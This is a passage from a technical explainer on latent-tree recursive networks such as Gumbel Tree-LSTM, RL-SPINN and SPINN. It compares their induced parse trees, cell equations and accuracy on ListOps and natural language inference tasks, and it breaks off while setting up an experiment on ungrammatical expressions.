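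Suppose the parser starts by giving a left-branching tree a probability of 0.6 and a right-branching tree 0.4. The cell then gets 1.5 times as much training on the left-branching tree, and its loss there falls to 0.5 while its loss on the right-branching tree is still 0.7. Because the left-branching tree now gives a lower loss, training raises its probability, and the cell gets even less training on the right-branching tree. If the parser had started at 0.4 and 0.6, the same process would have led to the right-branching tree. The two networks would be about equally accurate, provided the cell could have learned to use either tree well.

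Gumbel Tree-LSTM, the greedy merging network of Choi and colleagues, avoids REINFORCE. During training, it randomly samples a single merge from the candidates to compute its answer, but computes the gradient as if it had used a weighted mixture of all of them. This gives the parser a usable gradient, but a biased one, because it belongs to a slightly different calculation from the one the network performed. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this bias and accept it because the method works well in practice.

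### Five runs of the same network

If a latent-tree model did well because it had found a good grammar for English, training it again should produce roughly the same grammar. Williams and colleagues tested this by reimplementing RL-SPINN and Gumbel Tree-LSTM in shared code and training each five times on just under a million examples of natural language inference. The five runs had different random starting values and slightly different settings, such as the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting values. But if the task required a particular grammar, the model should still learn it when the settings change slightly.

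The study's closest comparison for Gumbel Tree-LSTM was SPINN-NC, which combines vectors in the same way but learns to parse from the Stanford Parser's trees. The table gives averages over five runs, measured on development sentences from MultiNLI, the more varied of the study's two inference datasets. Agreement is the F1 between the trees of two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs. "With RNN" means an RNN read the words before the first merge.

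| Network | Accuracy (%) | Agreement between runs | F1 with left-branching trees | F1 with Stanford Parser trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINN-NC, with RNN | 67.7 | 73.2 | 19.2 | 70.5 |
| SPINN-NC, without RNN | 68.7 | 67.6 | 20.6 | 64.1 |
| Gumbel Tree-LSTM, with RNN | 69.1 | 49.9 | 32.6 | 23.7 |
| Gumbel Tree-LSTM, without RNN | 63.5 | 41.2 | 30.8 | 27.5 |
| RL-SPINN, with RNN | 67.4 | 92.7 | 95.0 | 18.8 |
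| RL-SPINN, without RNN | 68.8 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 18.1 |
| Random trees | – | 32.6 | 27.9 | 27.0 |

The accuracy of the better version of Gumbel Tree-LSTM had a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points across five runs, yet two runs shared on average only half of their constituents. Random trees already share 32.6 per cent, so the runs got about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Perfect agreement is not a realistic standard, because even the runs of SPINN-NC, which all learned from the same gold trees, got only 60 per cent of the way. The version of Gumbel Tree-LSTM without the RNN got about an eighth of the way. Its average accuracy was low mostly because one run failed, and its best run reached 68.1 per cent.

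On the final test, where Williams and colleagues used the best of five runs, Gumbel Tree-LSTM scored 69.5 per cent on MultiNLI, SPINN-NC 68.1 and an ordinary LSTM 69.1. Without the RNN, SPINN-NC scored slightly higher than Gumbel Tree-LSTM, at 67.8 against 67.5. RL-SPINN roughly matched SPINN, the otherwise identical network trained to parse. Learning from conventional trees gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and neither latent-tree model learned to produce similar trees on its own. Gumbel Tree-LSTM also stayed close to chance on the Wall Street Journal text, where it scored 22.8 without the RNN, compared with 21.3 for random trees and 45.3 for SPINN-NC.

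RL-SPINN's runs agreed almost perfectly because nearly all its trees branched to the left, which makes it roughly an RNN. Williams and colleagues point out that this pattern is easy to learn, because a single high bias value in favour of merging is enough to make the parser merge whenever the stack allows it, whatever the words are. In some preliminary runs the model strayed from this pattern more often, and in one it settled on right-branching trees. They could also tune it to produce trees like those Yogatama and colleagues reported, which were about as close to the Stanford Parser's trees as to left-branching ones, with an F1 of 41 to 42 for each. When they tuned it only for accuracy on the task, it produced left-branching trees again. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a grammar unless the trees also depend on the words.

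The trees of Gumbel Tree-LSTM do depend on the words, and Williams and colleagues found some regularities in them. The trees tended to be shallow. The average word was 4.1 merges away from the final vector, compared with 3.9 in balanced trees, which split the sentence as evenly as possible, and 5.7 in the Stanford Parser's trees. Random trees are fairly shallow as well, at 4.4. The version with the RNN also paired the first two words of a sentence in 77.4 per cent of its trees, compared with about half of random or balanced trees. This gives a sensible unit if the sentence starts with "the" and a noun, but it also gives units such as "Kings frequently". The network paired the last two tokens about as often, and the final token was usually a full stop.

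The only partly sensible regularity was that Gumbel Tree-LSTM tended to pair negation words such as "not", "n't" and "no" with the word right after them. With the RNN, it did this about 67 per cent of the time, consistently across runs. Without the RNN, it did so over 90 per cent of the time in some runs but was less consistent. Random trees make this pairing in 34 per cent of sentences and balanced trees in 50 per cent, so the trees' shallow shape may explain some of the effect. The pairing makes sense when "not" modifies only the next word, but in "not at all" it produces "not at", which has no clear meaning and separates "at" from "all".

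The network treated other small words inconsistently. In a sentence about briefly discussing "the Nazi angle", it grouped "we briefly" and "discussed the". Williams and colleagues observe that if these groups were units of meaning, the sentence would be about those of us who are brief.

The parser's probabilities help explain the inconsistency. Gumbel Tree-LSTM gave many merges a probability below one in ten billion, mostly those that would have made the tree needlessly deep. It spread the remaining probability fairly evenly over the other merges, generally giving each more than one in a hundred. It had learned which shapes to avoid but distinguished only weakly among the remaining trees. At test time it picks the highest-scoring merge in every round, so very small differences in score can determine the printed tree.

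### Trees that ignore the words

If the parser mainly learns to avoid deep trees, a fixed shallow tree should do about as well. In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) compared five kinds of tree on ten tasks. Within each task, all five used the same type of cell and the same classifier or text generator. The conventional trees came from a parser and the learned trees from Gumbel Tree-LSTM. The balanced, left-branching and right-branching trees depended only on the number of words. The table shows averages over five runs for the five tasks most relevant to sentence structure, using networks in which an RNN first reads the words.

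| Task | Conventional | Learned | Balanced | Left-branching | Right-branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 82.8 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Relation between two nouns | 68.6 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| Type of conjunction between two sentences | 53.4 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 |
| Translation from English to Chinese | 22.2 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 23.1 |
| Reproducing the input sentence | 72.9 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 80.4 |

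The first three rows give accuracy, and the last two give BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely the network's output matches a reference text. The remaining tasks were topic classification, two versions of rating product reviews, sorting encyclopaedia entries and paraphrasing. On each of these, the best and worst trees scored less than one point apart. On all ten tasks, at least one of the three tree shapes that ignore the words beat both the conventional and the learned trees or came within 0.2 points of the better of those two.

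The result was similar without the RNN, so the context it gives the network before any merging starts does not seem to explain the result. Without the RNN, right-branching trees scored 54.7 for reproducing the sentence, compared with 44.3 for conventional trees and 39.5 for learned ones.

Shi and colleagues attribute the results to the number of merges between each word and the final vector, since each merge can lose information. In a balanced tree over 32 words, every word passes through five merges, while in a left-branching tree the first word passes through 31. To test this explanation, they generated random trees of varying depth. Starting from the whole sentence, they split each group of words in half with probability ρ, and otherwise split off just its last word. The trees are left-branching at ρ = 0 and balanced at ρ = 1. On the three tasks they tried, results generally improved as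 the trees became shallower.

The success of right-branching trees at generating text fits the same explanation. A text generator works from left to right, so a mistake in the first words spoils what follows, and right-branching trees keep the first words of the input closest to the final vector. To check this, Shi and colleagues measured how strongly each word affects the vector and found that the words on the left had the most effect in networks with right-branching trees.

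The tree's main effect in these networks is to set how many times the cell processes each word, which affects accuracy even when the groups have no meaning. If Gumbel Tree-LSTM settles on shallow trees for the same reason, we can learn something from its trees about how information reaches the classifier, but little about how the network interprets the sentence. Shi and colleagues do not conclude that conventional trees are useless. The sentences in their inference data average 11 words, which is too short for any kind of tree to make much difference.

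Language models trained with trees that ignore the words do much worse on tests of grammar itself. In *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025) trained language models to produce brackets along with the words. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and syntactic generalisation, which scores whether a model gives low probability to words that are unexpected under the grammar. The models below are all Transformers of similar size, and the real trees come from a conventional parser.

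| Brackets in the training text | Perplexity | Syntactic generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.31 | 64.1 |
| Real trees, with units of any number of parts | 19.97 | 73.1 |
| Real trees, binary | 22.68 | 78.1 |
| Left-branching trees | 21.93 | 54.2 |
| Right-branching trees | 21.22 | 42.5 |

Zhao and colleagues find that left- and right-branching trees do worse than the first kind of real tree on both perplexity and syntactic generalisation. The difference in perplexity is hard to interpret because the left- and right-branching trees are binary, and the model with binary real trees has a higher perplexity than either of them. The perplexities for all models with brackets are also upper limits, since summing over every possible tree is infeasible. The difference in syntactic generalisation is much clearer. Binary real trees score more than 20 points higher than left- or right-branching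 trees, and the models trained on trees that ignore the words score lower than the model with no brackets.

Unlike latent-tree models, these models got their trees from a parser and have no recursive cell, because Zhao and colleagues ran this comparison on a Transformer that treats brackets as ordinary symbols. The result therefore doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues, who measured different abilities in a different kind of network. It shows that the choice of tree can matter a great deal when a task depends on grammar. Tasks such as sorting reviews or judging entailment between short sentences may depend on grammar too little for a parser to learn anything from them.

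### Learning the right tree on ListOps

The right tree helps enormously on ListOps, a task made of nested lists of numbers, so indifference to grammar can't explain why the first latent-tree models failed to find it. Gumbel Tree-LSTM got 57.6 per cent of the answers right and RL-SPINN 60.7, while an LSTM, which has no parser to train, got 71.5. Part of the difficulty is that the network has to learn the operators and the brackets at the same time. It isn't told that MIN means the smallest number, so early in training even a perfect tree leads to wrong answers, and the parser isn't rewarded for finding it.

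Havrylov and colleagues reached 99.2 per cent with the same kind of greedy parser and the same kind of cell, by changing how the two learn. They made four main changes:

- The parser and the cell have separate learned numbers. In Gumbel Tree-LSTM, where the two are entangled, the cell's precise gradient drowns out the parser's noisy one.
- The parser learns from a comparison. The network measures the loss with a sampled tree and also with the tree it would choose at test time for the same input, and the difference tells the parser whether the sampled tree was an improvement. Without this comparison, a long expression looks like a parsing failure simply because long expressions are harder.
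- The parser takes up to 15 learning steps for each batch of sampled trees. A technique called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) removes the incentive to change the probability of a tree by more than a set proportion. The parser can therefore keep up with the cell without lurching from one strategy to another.
- A bonus for keeping probability spread over many trees discourages the parser from settling on one strategy too early.

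When they let the parser and the cell share their numbers again, accuracy fell to 64.7 per cent. They also varied the comparison and PPO separately, with five runs for each combination:

| What the parser compares a tree's result with | Accuracy without PPO (%) | Accuracy with PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.2 | 66.5 |
| A moving average of recent results | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| The test-time tree for the same input | 64.0 | 99.2 |

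Neither change helped on its own, but together they gave at least 98.2 per cent in every run. With the moving average and PPO, five runs of the same method ranged from 59.4 to 96.0 per cent. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. Replacing Adadelta with Adam, another standard optimiser, lowered the average to 73.0 per cent, although the best of five runs still reached 99.0. All these experiments used the same data and task, and the right tree was always available to the parser. Whether the network learned to solve the task depended on details of training that a printed tree does not show.

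Havrylov and colleagues infer from the network's near-perfect accuracy that their parser found the correct strategy. The inference is reasonable, since the network was trained on expressions of up to 130 symbols and did nearly as well on expressions of up to 1,000.

The same method gave very different results on natural language. On MultiNLI it reached 70.7 per cent accuracy, with a spread of 0.3 points, beating the 69.5 that Williams and colleagues had measured for Gumbel Tree-LSTM. But two of the four networks had collapsed into left-branching trees. Havrylov and colleagues attributed this to the settings, which they had chosen by searching for the highest accuracy. Those settings turned off two of the safeguards against coadaptation by leaving out the bonus for variety and allowing the parser only one learning step per batch. On inference and sentiment analysis, they found the parsers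 generally spread their probability out rather than concentrating it on any particular grammar, and the trees were close to balanced.

Coadaptation only partly explains the odd trees. With better training, the parser learns the structure of tasks that require it, such as ListOps. On the natural-language tasks, better training improved accuracy slightly but still did little to push the parser toward grammatical trees.

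### Task-specific trees

A tree that disagrees with grammar may still be the right one for the task. Choi and colleagues argued for task-specific trees partly because, in all their experiments, their network outperformed earlier recursive networks that used conventional trees. Havrylov and colleagues make the related point that annotators drew gold trees for purposes other than these tasks.

Some evidence suggests that having a tree can help a network even if linguists would not recognise the tree. In tests by Williams and colleagues, Gumbel Tree-LSTM scored 1.3 points higher on MultiNLI than a similar network with balanced trees, so shallowness alone may not account for its success. Corro and Titov found that their network did substantially better when its links between words had to form a tree than when they could form any graph. They also accept that learned structures of this kind tend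 not to resemble any accepted grammar.

A tree can disagree with grammar and still be faithful. A strange grouping such as "discussed the" might even be the most useful part of the tree, because it could show that the network needs something different from what linguists expect.

Disagreement between runs undermines the defence that strange trees reflect what the task requires. If the task calls for grouping "discussed the", other equally accurate networks should tend to form the same unit. Runs could still differ if the task allowed several equally good grammars and each run settled on one. ListOps allows this to a small extent, since a network can merge the numbers in a short list in more than one order without misreading it. But a network with its own grammar should apply it consistently, and Gumbel Tree-LSTM treats articles, prepositions and modifiers inconsistently. RL-SPINN is consistent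 only because its trees barely depend on the words.

Someone who asks why a network grouped certain words usually wants a reason related to the sentence or the task. If another run reaches the same accuracy with a different grouping, the reason may be the random starting values and the tendencies that the cell and the parser developed early in training. That explanation would be correct, but the reader would learn nothing about the sentence from it. Patterns that recur across runs, such as the pairing of "not" with the next word, are better evidence of which groupings help with the task than any single tree.

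Each trained cell may depend heavily on the trees of its own parser, because it learned from them. Another cell, trained from a different starting point, does equally well with different trees, but this variation between runs does not show that either network could do without its own.

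## How the recursive cell can override the parser

A recursive network can work well with a bad parse tree only if its cell compensates for the tree. The cell could override the parser by copying one child, or by outputting a vector that keeps both children separate for later use, instead of combining them. Whether it can do either depends on its equations, and how far it can override the parser depends on how much information one vector can hold.

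### The Tree-LSTM

Gumbel Tree-LSTM, RL-SPINN and the network of Havrylov and colleagues all use the Tree-LSTM cell. *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Tai, Socher and Manning, 2015) introduced it for trees that came from a parser or from annotators. An ordinary LSTM carries one memory from word to word, but a merge in a Tree-LSTM receives two, one from each child. Each node has a memory c and an output h, the part of the memory that the node exposes to the rest of the network.

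The cell begins with the outputs of the left and right child, hl and hr, and computes four gates and some new content:

- **Keep left:** fl = σ(Wl·[hl, hr] + bl)
- **Keep right:** fr = σ(Wr·[hl, hr] + br)
- **Write:** i = σ(Wi·[hl, hr] + bi)
- **Expose:** o = σ(Wo·[hl, hr] + bo)
- **New content:** z = tanh(Wz·[hl, hr] + bz)

The network learns every W and b during training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Each gate is a vector with a separate value for every position in the memory. The cell then computes the parent's memory and output, where ⊙ means multiplying position by position:

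c = fl ⊙ cl + fr ⊙ cr + i ⊙ z

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

Tai and colleagues call the two keep gates forget gates and read a value near 0 as "forget" and a value near 1 as "preserve". In their example, a node joins a noun phrase on the left to a verb phrase on the right. If the task depends mostly on the verb phrase, the cell can learn to bring the left gate, fl, close to 0 and the right gate, fr, close to 1. *Long Short-Term Memory Over Tree Structures* (2015) describes a similar cell with left and right forget gates. Its diagram shows each connection as either passing or blocking information, but the paper explains that the real gates can also pass part of the information.

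Both keep gates depend on both children. Tai and colleagues point out that the left child's output can raise or lower the gate on the right child's memory. The cell can therefore learn to respond to a bad merge, using one gate setting for children that belong together and another for children that do not.

The expose gate lets the cell carry information without using it. The next merge computes its gates from h alone, and the final classifier also uses only h, so a number can stay in c without affecting the gates or the classifier until a later merge exposes it.

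### The Gated Recursive Cell

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea obtained their ListOps results mainly with another cell, the Gated Recursive Cell, which *Ordered Memory* introduced and modelled on a layer of the Transformer. Here each node has only one vector. For children l and r, the cell computes

(gl, gr, gn, u) = W2·GELU(W1·[l, r] + b1) + b2

v = LN(σ(gl) ⊙ l + σ(gr) ⊙ r + σ(gn) ⊙ u)

The first line produces the new content u and three gates, one each for keeping the left child, keeping the right child and writing u. GELU is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and suppresses negative ones. LN (layer normalisation) shifts and rescales the numbers in each vector so that every vector has the same average and spread.

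The cell computes its gates with two layers instead of one, and the middle layer is four times as wide as a child's vector. This helps a gate respond to a combination of inputs, such as a left child that ends in an open list and a right child that starts with a closing bracket. Rescaling by LN also makes copying easier, because the keep gate does not have to be exactly 1. If the gates halve every number in l and let in nothing else, LN restores the original scale.

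An experiment in *Ordered Memory* suggests that gates matter more when the network has to find the tree itself. In its logical inference task, a network reads two formulas built from six variables with "and", "or" and "not", and determines how they are related. On formulas with 12 operations, twice as many as in training, the full network got 92 per cent right, but replacing its Gated Recursive Cell with a plain cell without gates lowered this to 53 per cent. The same change lowered accuracy on ListOps from 99.97 to 63.1 per cent. When given the correct trees for the logic formulas, however, the plain cell scored 96 per cent and the Gated Recursive Cell 92 per cent.

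One explanation is that a network with a soft or partly wrong tree needs a cell that can pass a child through unchanged, while a network with the correct tree can combine the children every time. Another is that a plain cell may be harder to train inside *Ordered Memory*, which applies its cell many times for each word. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Copying, ignoring and storing a child

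The Tree-LSTM's memory equation allows several kinds of merge, depending on the gates:

| Keep left | Keep right | Write | New memory | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | cl | copies the left child and ignores the right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | cr | copies the right child and ignores the left |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | z | replaces both with new content |
| 1 in the first half, 0 in the second | 0 in the first half, 1 in the second | 0 | first half of cl, second half of cr | stores parts of both side by side |

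A printed tree looks the same in all four cases. After the first kind of merge, the parent's memory is the same as the left child's, and the right child adds nothing to it.

The last row shows how a cell can postpone a decision. If the parser merges two pieces too early, the cell can keep both in separate positions and combine them at a later node, when the rest of the phrase has arrived. This works only if the two children use different positions. Two digits probably use the same ones, since the network encodes them in the same way, and the keep gates cannot move a number to another position. The cell can still move it through the new content, because the matrix Wz can turn what the right child exposes into a pattern for another part of the memory.

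Ray Chowdhury and Caragea use this flexibility to help explain why their beam search works even though it discards most trees outright. One of their two reasons is that a rich enough cell can tolerate local errors in the tree by organising its hidden states better.

### One answer along two wrong trees

The expression [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7] 0] lets a reader trace an override merge by merge. The cell contents below are a constructed example of what a cell would have to hold, not measurements from a trained network. First, suppose the tree branches to the left throughout, so that each merge adds the next symbol.

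| Symbol added | Operators and values held afterwards | What the cell does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (to [MAX) | MAX: 2 so far | combines the two |
| [MIN | MAX: 2 so far; MIN: nothing yet | stores the new operator beside the old |
| 4 | MAX: 2 so far; MIN: 4 so far | leaves MAX alone and updates MIN |
| 7 | MAX: 2 so far; MIN: 4 so far | copies the left child |
| ] | MAX: 4 so far | closes MIN and passes its 4 to MAX |
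| 0 | MAX: 4 so far | copies the left child |
| ] | the number 4 | closes MAX |

This tree has no constituent for [MIN 4 7 ], but the cell still computes its value when it reaches the first closing bracket.

Now take a stranger tree, which makes "7 ] 0" a unit:

((([MAX 2) (([MIN 4) ((7 ]) 0))) ])

The induced tree joins the last number of the inner list to a number from the outer list before either is combined with its operator.

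| Stretch of input merged | What the cell must hold afterwards |
|---|---|
| 7 ] | 7 as the last item of some list, which then closes |
| 7 ] 0 | 7 as the last item of a list that closes; then 0 for the list around it |
| [MIN 4 | MIN: 4 so far |
| [MIN 4 7 ] 0 | 4 and 0, for a list with an unknown operator |
| [MAX 2 | MAX: 2 so far |
| [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 | MAX: 4 so far |
| [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ] | the number 4 |

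The first two merges only store their inputs. The cell can't reduce 7 and 0 to a single number, because they belong to different lists and both operators are outside the merged span. In the fourth row, the inner list gets its operator. The cell reduces 4 and 7 to the smaller, 4, but has to keep this 4 separate from the 0 because the outer operator is still unknown.

Each of the two trees shares four of its seven constituents with the gold tree, an F1 of 57. In the illustration, the network interpreted the expression in the usual way and used the second tree only to set the order in which the cell received its inputs. Someone who saw only that tree and the correct answer might wrongly conclude that the network had found an unusual interpretation or had guessed.

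### The memory a wrong tree needs

A cell can postpone decisions only while it has room to store them. The room it needs for a piece of a ListOps expression depends on the p closing brackets and q opening brackets that remain unmatched after every complete list within the piece is evaluated.

The q open lists have known operators. For MAX, MIN and SUM_MOD, one digit is enough to hold the result so far, and only MED requires the numbers themselves. The p closing brackets end lists that began outside the piece, so their operators are unknown. The loose numbers before, between and after these brackets form up to p + 1 groups. Because the operator for any group could be MED, the cell generally has to keep every number in the group, though not their order. A group of up to five digits can be any of 3,003 collections, while the maximum so far in an open MAX list has only ten possible values.

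In a left-branching tree, every piece built so far starts at the beginning of the expression, so p is always 0 and q is the number of lists still open. Nangia and Bowman expected RNNs to struggle with deep nesting for this reason. A tree that cuts through the middle of lists creates pieces with unmatched opening and closing brackets, and the cell usually has to hold more information. This requirement is a worst case, because some information becomes irrelevant. For example, an open MAX list that already contains a 9 will give 9 whatever follows, so the cell only has to find where that list ends.

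Some parse trees require the cell to compute more within a single merge. Suppose a balanced tree splits an expression at a point where six lists are open. The last merge then joins a left half with six unapplied operators to a right half with six closing brackets. In that one merge, the cell has to finish the innermost list, pass its result to the next list, and repeat this until it has closed all six. In a left-branching tree, the cell never has to close more than one list per merge.

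Precision is another limit, because a gate can approach 1 but never reach it. If a Tree-LSTM holds a number with a gate value of 0.999, 91 per cent of it remains after 99 merges but only 37 per cent after 999. The rescaling in the Gated Recursive Cell can undo a loss that is uniform across the vector, but not one that varies by position.

Wider vectors give a network more space, but at the sizes tested on ListOps, learning to organise that space seems to be the greater difficulty. Nangia and Bowman found that a Tree-LSTM given the gold trees answered 94.7 per cent of problems correctly with vectors of 48 numbers, and 98.7 per cent with 128. In their best runs, an ordinary LSTM got 73.3 per cent with 128 numbers and 74.4 per cent with 1,024. Nangia and Bowman accept that a large enough RNN could in principle solve the task, and more training data did help the LSTM.

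Some trees that differ from the gold tree do not require extra memory. Nangia and Bowman show an example in which RL-SPINN correctly answered 7 using such a tree, which grouped three operators together. They explain that this grouping did no harm because all three operators were SUM_MOD. Adding nested sums gives the same result as adding all the numbers in one list, so the cell does not need to keep the lists apart.

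On the logical inference task in *Ordered Memory*, the F1 of the induced trees averaged 84.3 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4, while accuracy hardly varied. The trees differed in how they grouped consecutive operations, and *Ordered Memory* describes all of them as valid ways to compute the answer. A low F1 combined with a correct answer therefore establishes override only if the tree also separates things that the calculation needs together.

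### Accuracy on ListOps with trees that ignore the expression

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea tested how well a cell can handle such trees by training the Gated Recursive Cell on ListOps with several kinds of tree. They trained all the networks on expressions of up to 100 symbols. The original test set contains mostly similar expressions and some longer ones. The table gives the median percentage of correct answers over three runs.

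| Trees | Original test set | 200–300 symbols | 500–600 symbols | 900–1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 99.95 | 99.88 | 99.85 | 100 |
| Left to right | 84.05 | 33.85 | 20.2 | 15.1 |
| Random | 70.56 | 48.7 | 45.35 | 37.53 |
| Balanced | 59.4 | 44.85 | 43.35 | 35.7 |
| Learned by a greedy parser | 74.89 | 47.6 | 43.85 | 37.9 |

The 15.1 per cent accuracy of left-to-right merging on the longest expressions may be little better than a network would get by always giving the same answer. Nangia and Bowman describe the ten possible answers as balanced, so always giving the most common one should be right about 10 per cent of the time on the original test set. The rate could be somewhat different for the longer expressions, which Havrylov and colleagues generated separately. MAX favours high digits and MIN low ones, so if every outermost list held five independent random digits, 0 and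 9 would each be the answer about 13 per cent of the time.

A network that evaluates nothing can also score higher than one that always gives the most common answer. Under the same assumption, a network that read only the first operator and answered 9 for MAX, 0 for MIN, 4 for MED and any digit for SUM_MOD would be right about 28 per cent of the time. Real lists vary in length and contain other lists, so this figure is only a rough guide, but partial strategies of this kind could account for much of the 35 to 38 per cent scored on the longest expressions.

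They are a much less likely explanation for the scores on the original test set. A network with random trees answered 70.56 per cent of the expressions correctly, even though its trees had nothing to do with the brackets. The results with random and balanced trees are very poor as solutions to ListOps, as Ray Chowdhury and Caragea say, but they show how much a cell can do with an unsuitable tree. The cell must often have kept numbers and operators separate after the tree had combined them.

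Left-to-right merging did best of the three on the original test set and worst on everything longer. The memory argument offers a partial explanation for its success on the original test set, since a left-branching tree leaves no closing bracket without a partner and closes one list at a time. Its poor results on longer expressions probably have more to do with the number of merges. When an expression grows from 100 symbols to 1,000, the number of merges between the first symbol and the final vector rises from 99 to 999 in a left-branching tree, but only from 7 to 10 in a balanced one. Nesting is a less obvious cause, because the training expressions and the long test expressions have the same maximum depth of 20, although long expressions may come closer to it on average.

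The last row matters for interpreting the trees of a latent-tree model. The greedy parser gained about four percentage points over random trees on the original test set and almost nothing on the longest expressions. A cell can therefore achieve most of the model's accuracy with trees that contain no information about the expression, so being right three times out of four does not show that the model's trees are mostly sensible.

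In these experiments, however, each cell was trained and tested on the same kind of tree. A cell that receives random trees from the start benefits from learning to store and sort its inputs. A cell trained alongside a good parser needs this ability much less, and might fail completely if its trees suddenly became random. The scores therefore show what a cell can learn to do, but not whether the cell in a given latent-tree model does it. Testing that would require changing the trees of a trained network.

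On natural language, the tree made even less difference. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's network with random trees got 72.2 per cent right on one of the standard MultiNLI test sets, compared with 71.6 for their beam search model and 71.2 for the greedy parser. When the test sentences were lengthened with irrelevant true statements, the network with random trees scored 61.4 per cent and the beam search model 64.7. It is difficult to tell whether the cell overrode the random trees or the task hardly depended on the tree, because the task may require too little sentence structure for a bad grouping to lower accuracy.

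### Leaf encoders

In all the ListOps examples above, the model cannot finish processing part of the expression until it has information from outside that part. Many latent-tree models remove this restriction with a leaf encoder, an RNN that reads the words before the first merge.

In the constructed example, if the vectors for "7", "]" and "0" already indicated that a MIN list with a 4 and a MAX list with a 2 were open, the cell could work out the answer inside "7 ] 0". In the extreme case, a leaf encoder that reads in both directions puts everything the classifier needs into one word's vector. The cell then only has to copy that vector at every merge, and it reaches the root whatever the tree.

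In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a leaf encoder made the largest difference when a network had to reproduce its input sentence. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Trees | Without leaf encoder | With leaf encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Learned (Gumbel Tree-LSTM) | 39.5 | 75.3 |
| Conventional | 44.3 | 72.9 |
| Balanced | 49.4 | 76.0 |
| Left-branching | 48.0 | 72.9 |
| Right-branching | 54.7 | 80.4 |

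An RNN of the same type as the leaf encoder, with no tree on top, scored 67.0, higher than any of the trees without a leaf encoder. Much of the combined networks' performance may therefore come from the encoder. The choice of tree also mattered less with the encoder, as the gap between the best and worst trees shrank from 15.2 points to 7.5.

Reproducing a sentence is an extreme case, because the final vector has to preserve every word. On natural language inference, the leaf encoder raised the score of the learned trees only from 80.4 to 82.9 per cent, and it made no difference on sorting news articles by topic. The encoder also adds parameters to the network, so some of the improvement could come from size alone. Shi and colleagues doubt that size explains all of it, since left-branching trees with a leaf encoder have as many parameters as balanced ones and did worse on most tasks.

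Results from Williams and colleagues show more directly how a leaf encoder can compensate for a bad tree. They trained a network from the SPINN family with trees from the Stanford Parser and then with random trees. On MultiNLI, accuracy was 1.4 percentage points lower with random trees when the network had no leaf encoder (66.2 per cent against 67.6), but only 0.2 points lower when it had one (68.0 against 68.2). On the Stanford inference data, the encoder reduced the gap from 1.3 points to 0.3. These figures come from the best of five runs, and differences this small could partly be chance, but the pattern was the same on both datasets.

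Williams and colleagues found that the leaf encoder's effect was sometimes substantial but could help or hurt performance. Gumbel Tree-LSTM, for instance, scored two points higher with it on MultiNLI and slightly lower on the Stanford data. The encoder lets information bypass the tree, and how much a network uses this bypass depends on the network and the task.

### SPINN's tracking network

SPINN, the network from which RL-SPINN descends, has another route, which stays open during the merges. Bowman, Gauthier and colleagues (2016), in *A Fast Unified Model for Parsing and Sentence Understanding*, gave it a small additional LSTM, the tracking network, that runs alongside the stack. At every step, the tracking network reads the next word and the top two items on the stack and updates its own state e. The parser uses e to choose between adding a word and merging. The cell uses it as well, so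 a merge has three inputs instead of two:

v = R(a, b, e)

Adding e to the Tree-LSTM equations means replacing [hl, hr] with [hl, hr, e] in every gate and in the new content. The printed tree shows a and b but not e, which can contain information about anything the network has read up to that point.

Bowman and colleagues added this connection to help with ambiguous words. An RNN can interpret a word using the words before it, while a recursive network often has only one neighbouring word as context at the first merge. The tracking network supplies what they call a low-resolution summary of the sentence so far. In their best networks, this summary held 61 or 79 numbers, compared with 300 in each output vector on the stack, so it could not have carried the whole sentence in full detail.

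On the Stanford inference data, an ordinary LSTM was 80.6 per cent accurate. The recursive network, using trees from an external parser, was 80.9 per cent accurate without the tracking network and 83.2 per cent with it. The trees alone therefore gave almost no advantage over reading from left to right, and most of the improvement came from the tracking network, which the trees do not represent.

The complete SPINN, which produces its own trees after learning from the external parser's, scored 82.6 per cent. Its parser chose the same operation as the external parser 92.4 per cent of the time, but the errors were spread over many sentences. Most sentences got a partly invalid sequence of operations that either left out a few words or included some of the empty symbols that pad short sentences. Bowman and colleagues were surprised that the network still beat the LSTM. They suspect that it uses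 the tree to build short phrases and relies at least partly on the tracking network to combine them. If so, the upper part of a SPINN tree is a poor guide to how the network combined the phrases.

Williams and colleagues later repeated the comparison, cutting the connection between the tracking network and the cell while leaving the parser's connection in place, and found no clear loss in accuracy. With a leaf encoder, the intact network scored 81.9 per cent on the Stanford data and 66.9 on MultiNLI, while the cut version scored 81.6 and 68.1. Without a leaf encoder, the cut version was slightly ahead on both. The tracking network may therefore have contributed less to the answers than the original experiment suggested, at least in this reimplementation.

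The connection still matters for interpreting a tree because, like a leaf encoder, it lets a node depend on words outside its phrase. Gumbel Tree-LSTM without a leaf encoder has neither the connection nor the encoder, so any override in that model must happen inside the cell.

### Grammatical information in the parser and in the cell

Havrylov and colleagues found that the cell's vectors in their ListOps network contain little information about structure. If the cell routinely corrected its parser, one would expect them to contain a good deal. The parser and the cell are separate, and each produces its own vector for the whole expression, so the contents of the two vectors can be compared.

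The parser's final vectors for different expressions were almost identical. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, and the average over the test set was 0.998. Either the parser had learned to give all valid expressions the same vector, or its vectors contained nothing of interest. Each test expression was then made ungrammatical, by deleting one operator or one closing bracket, to find out which was true.

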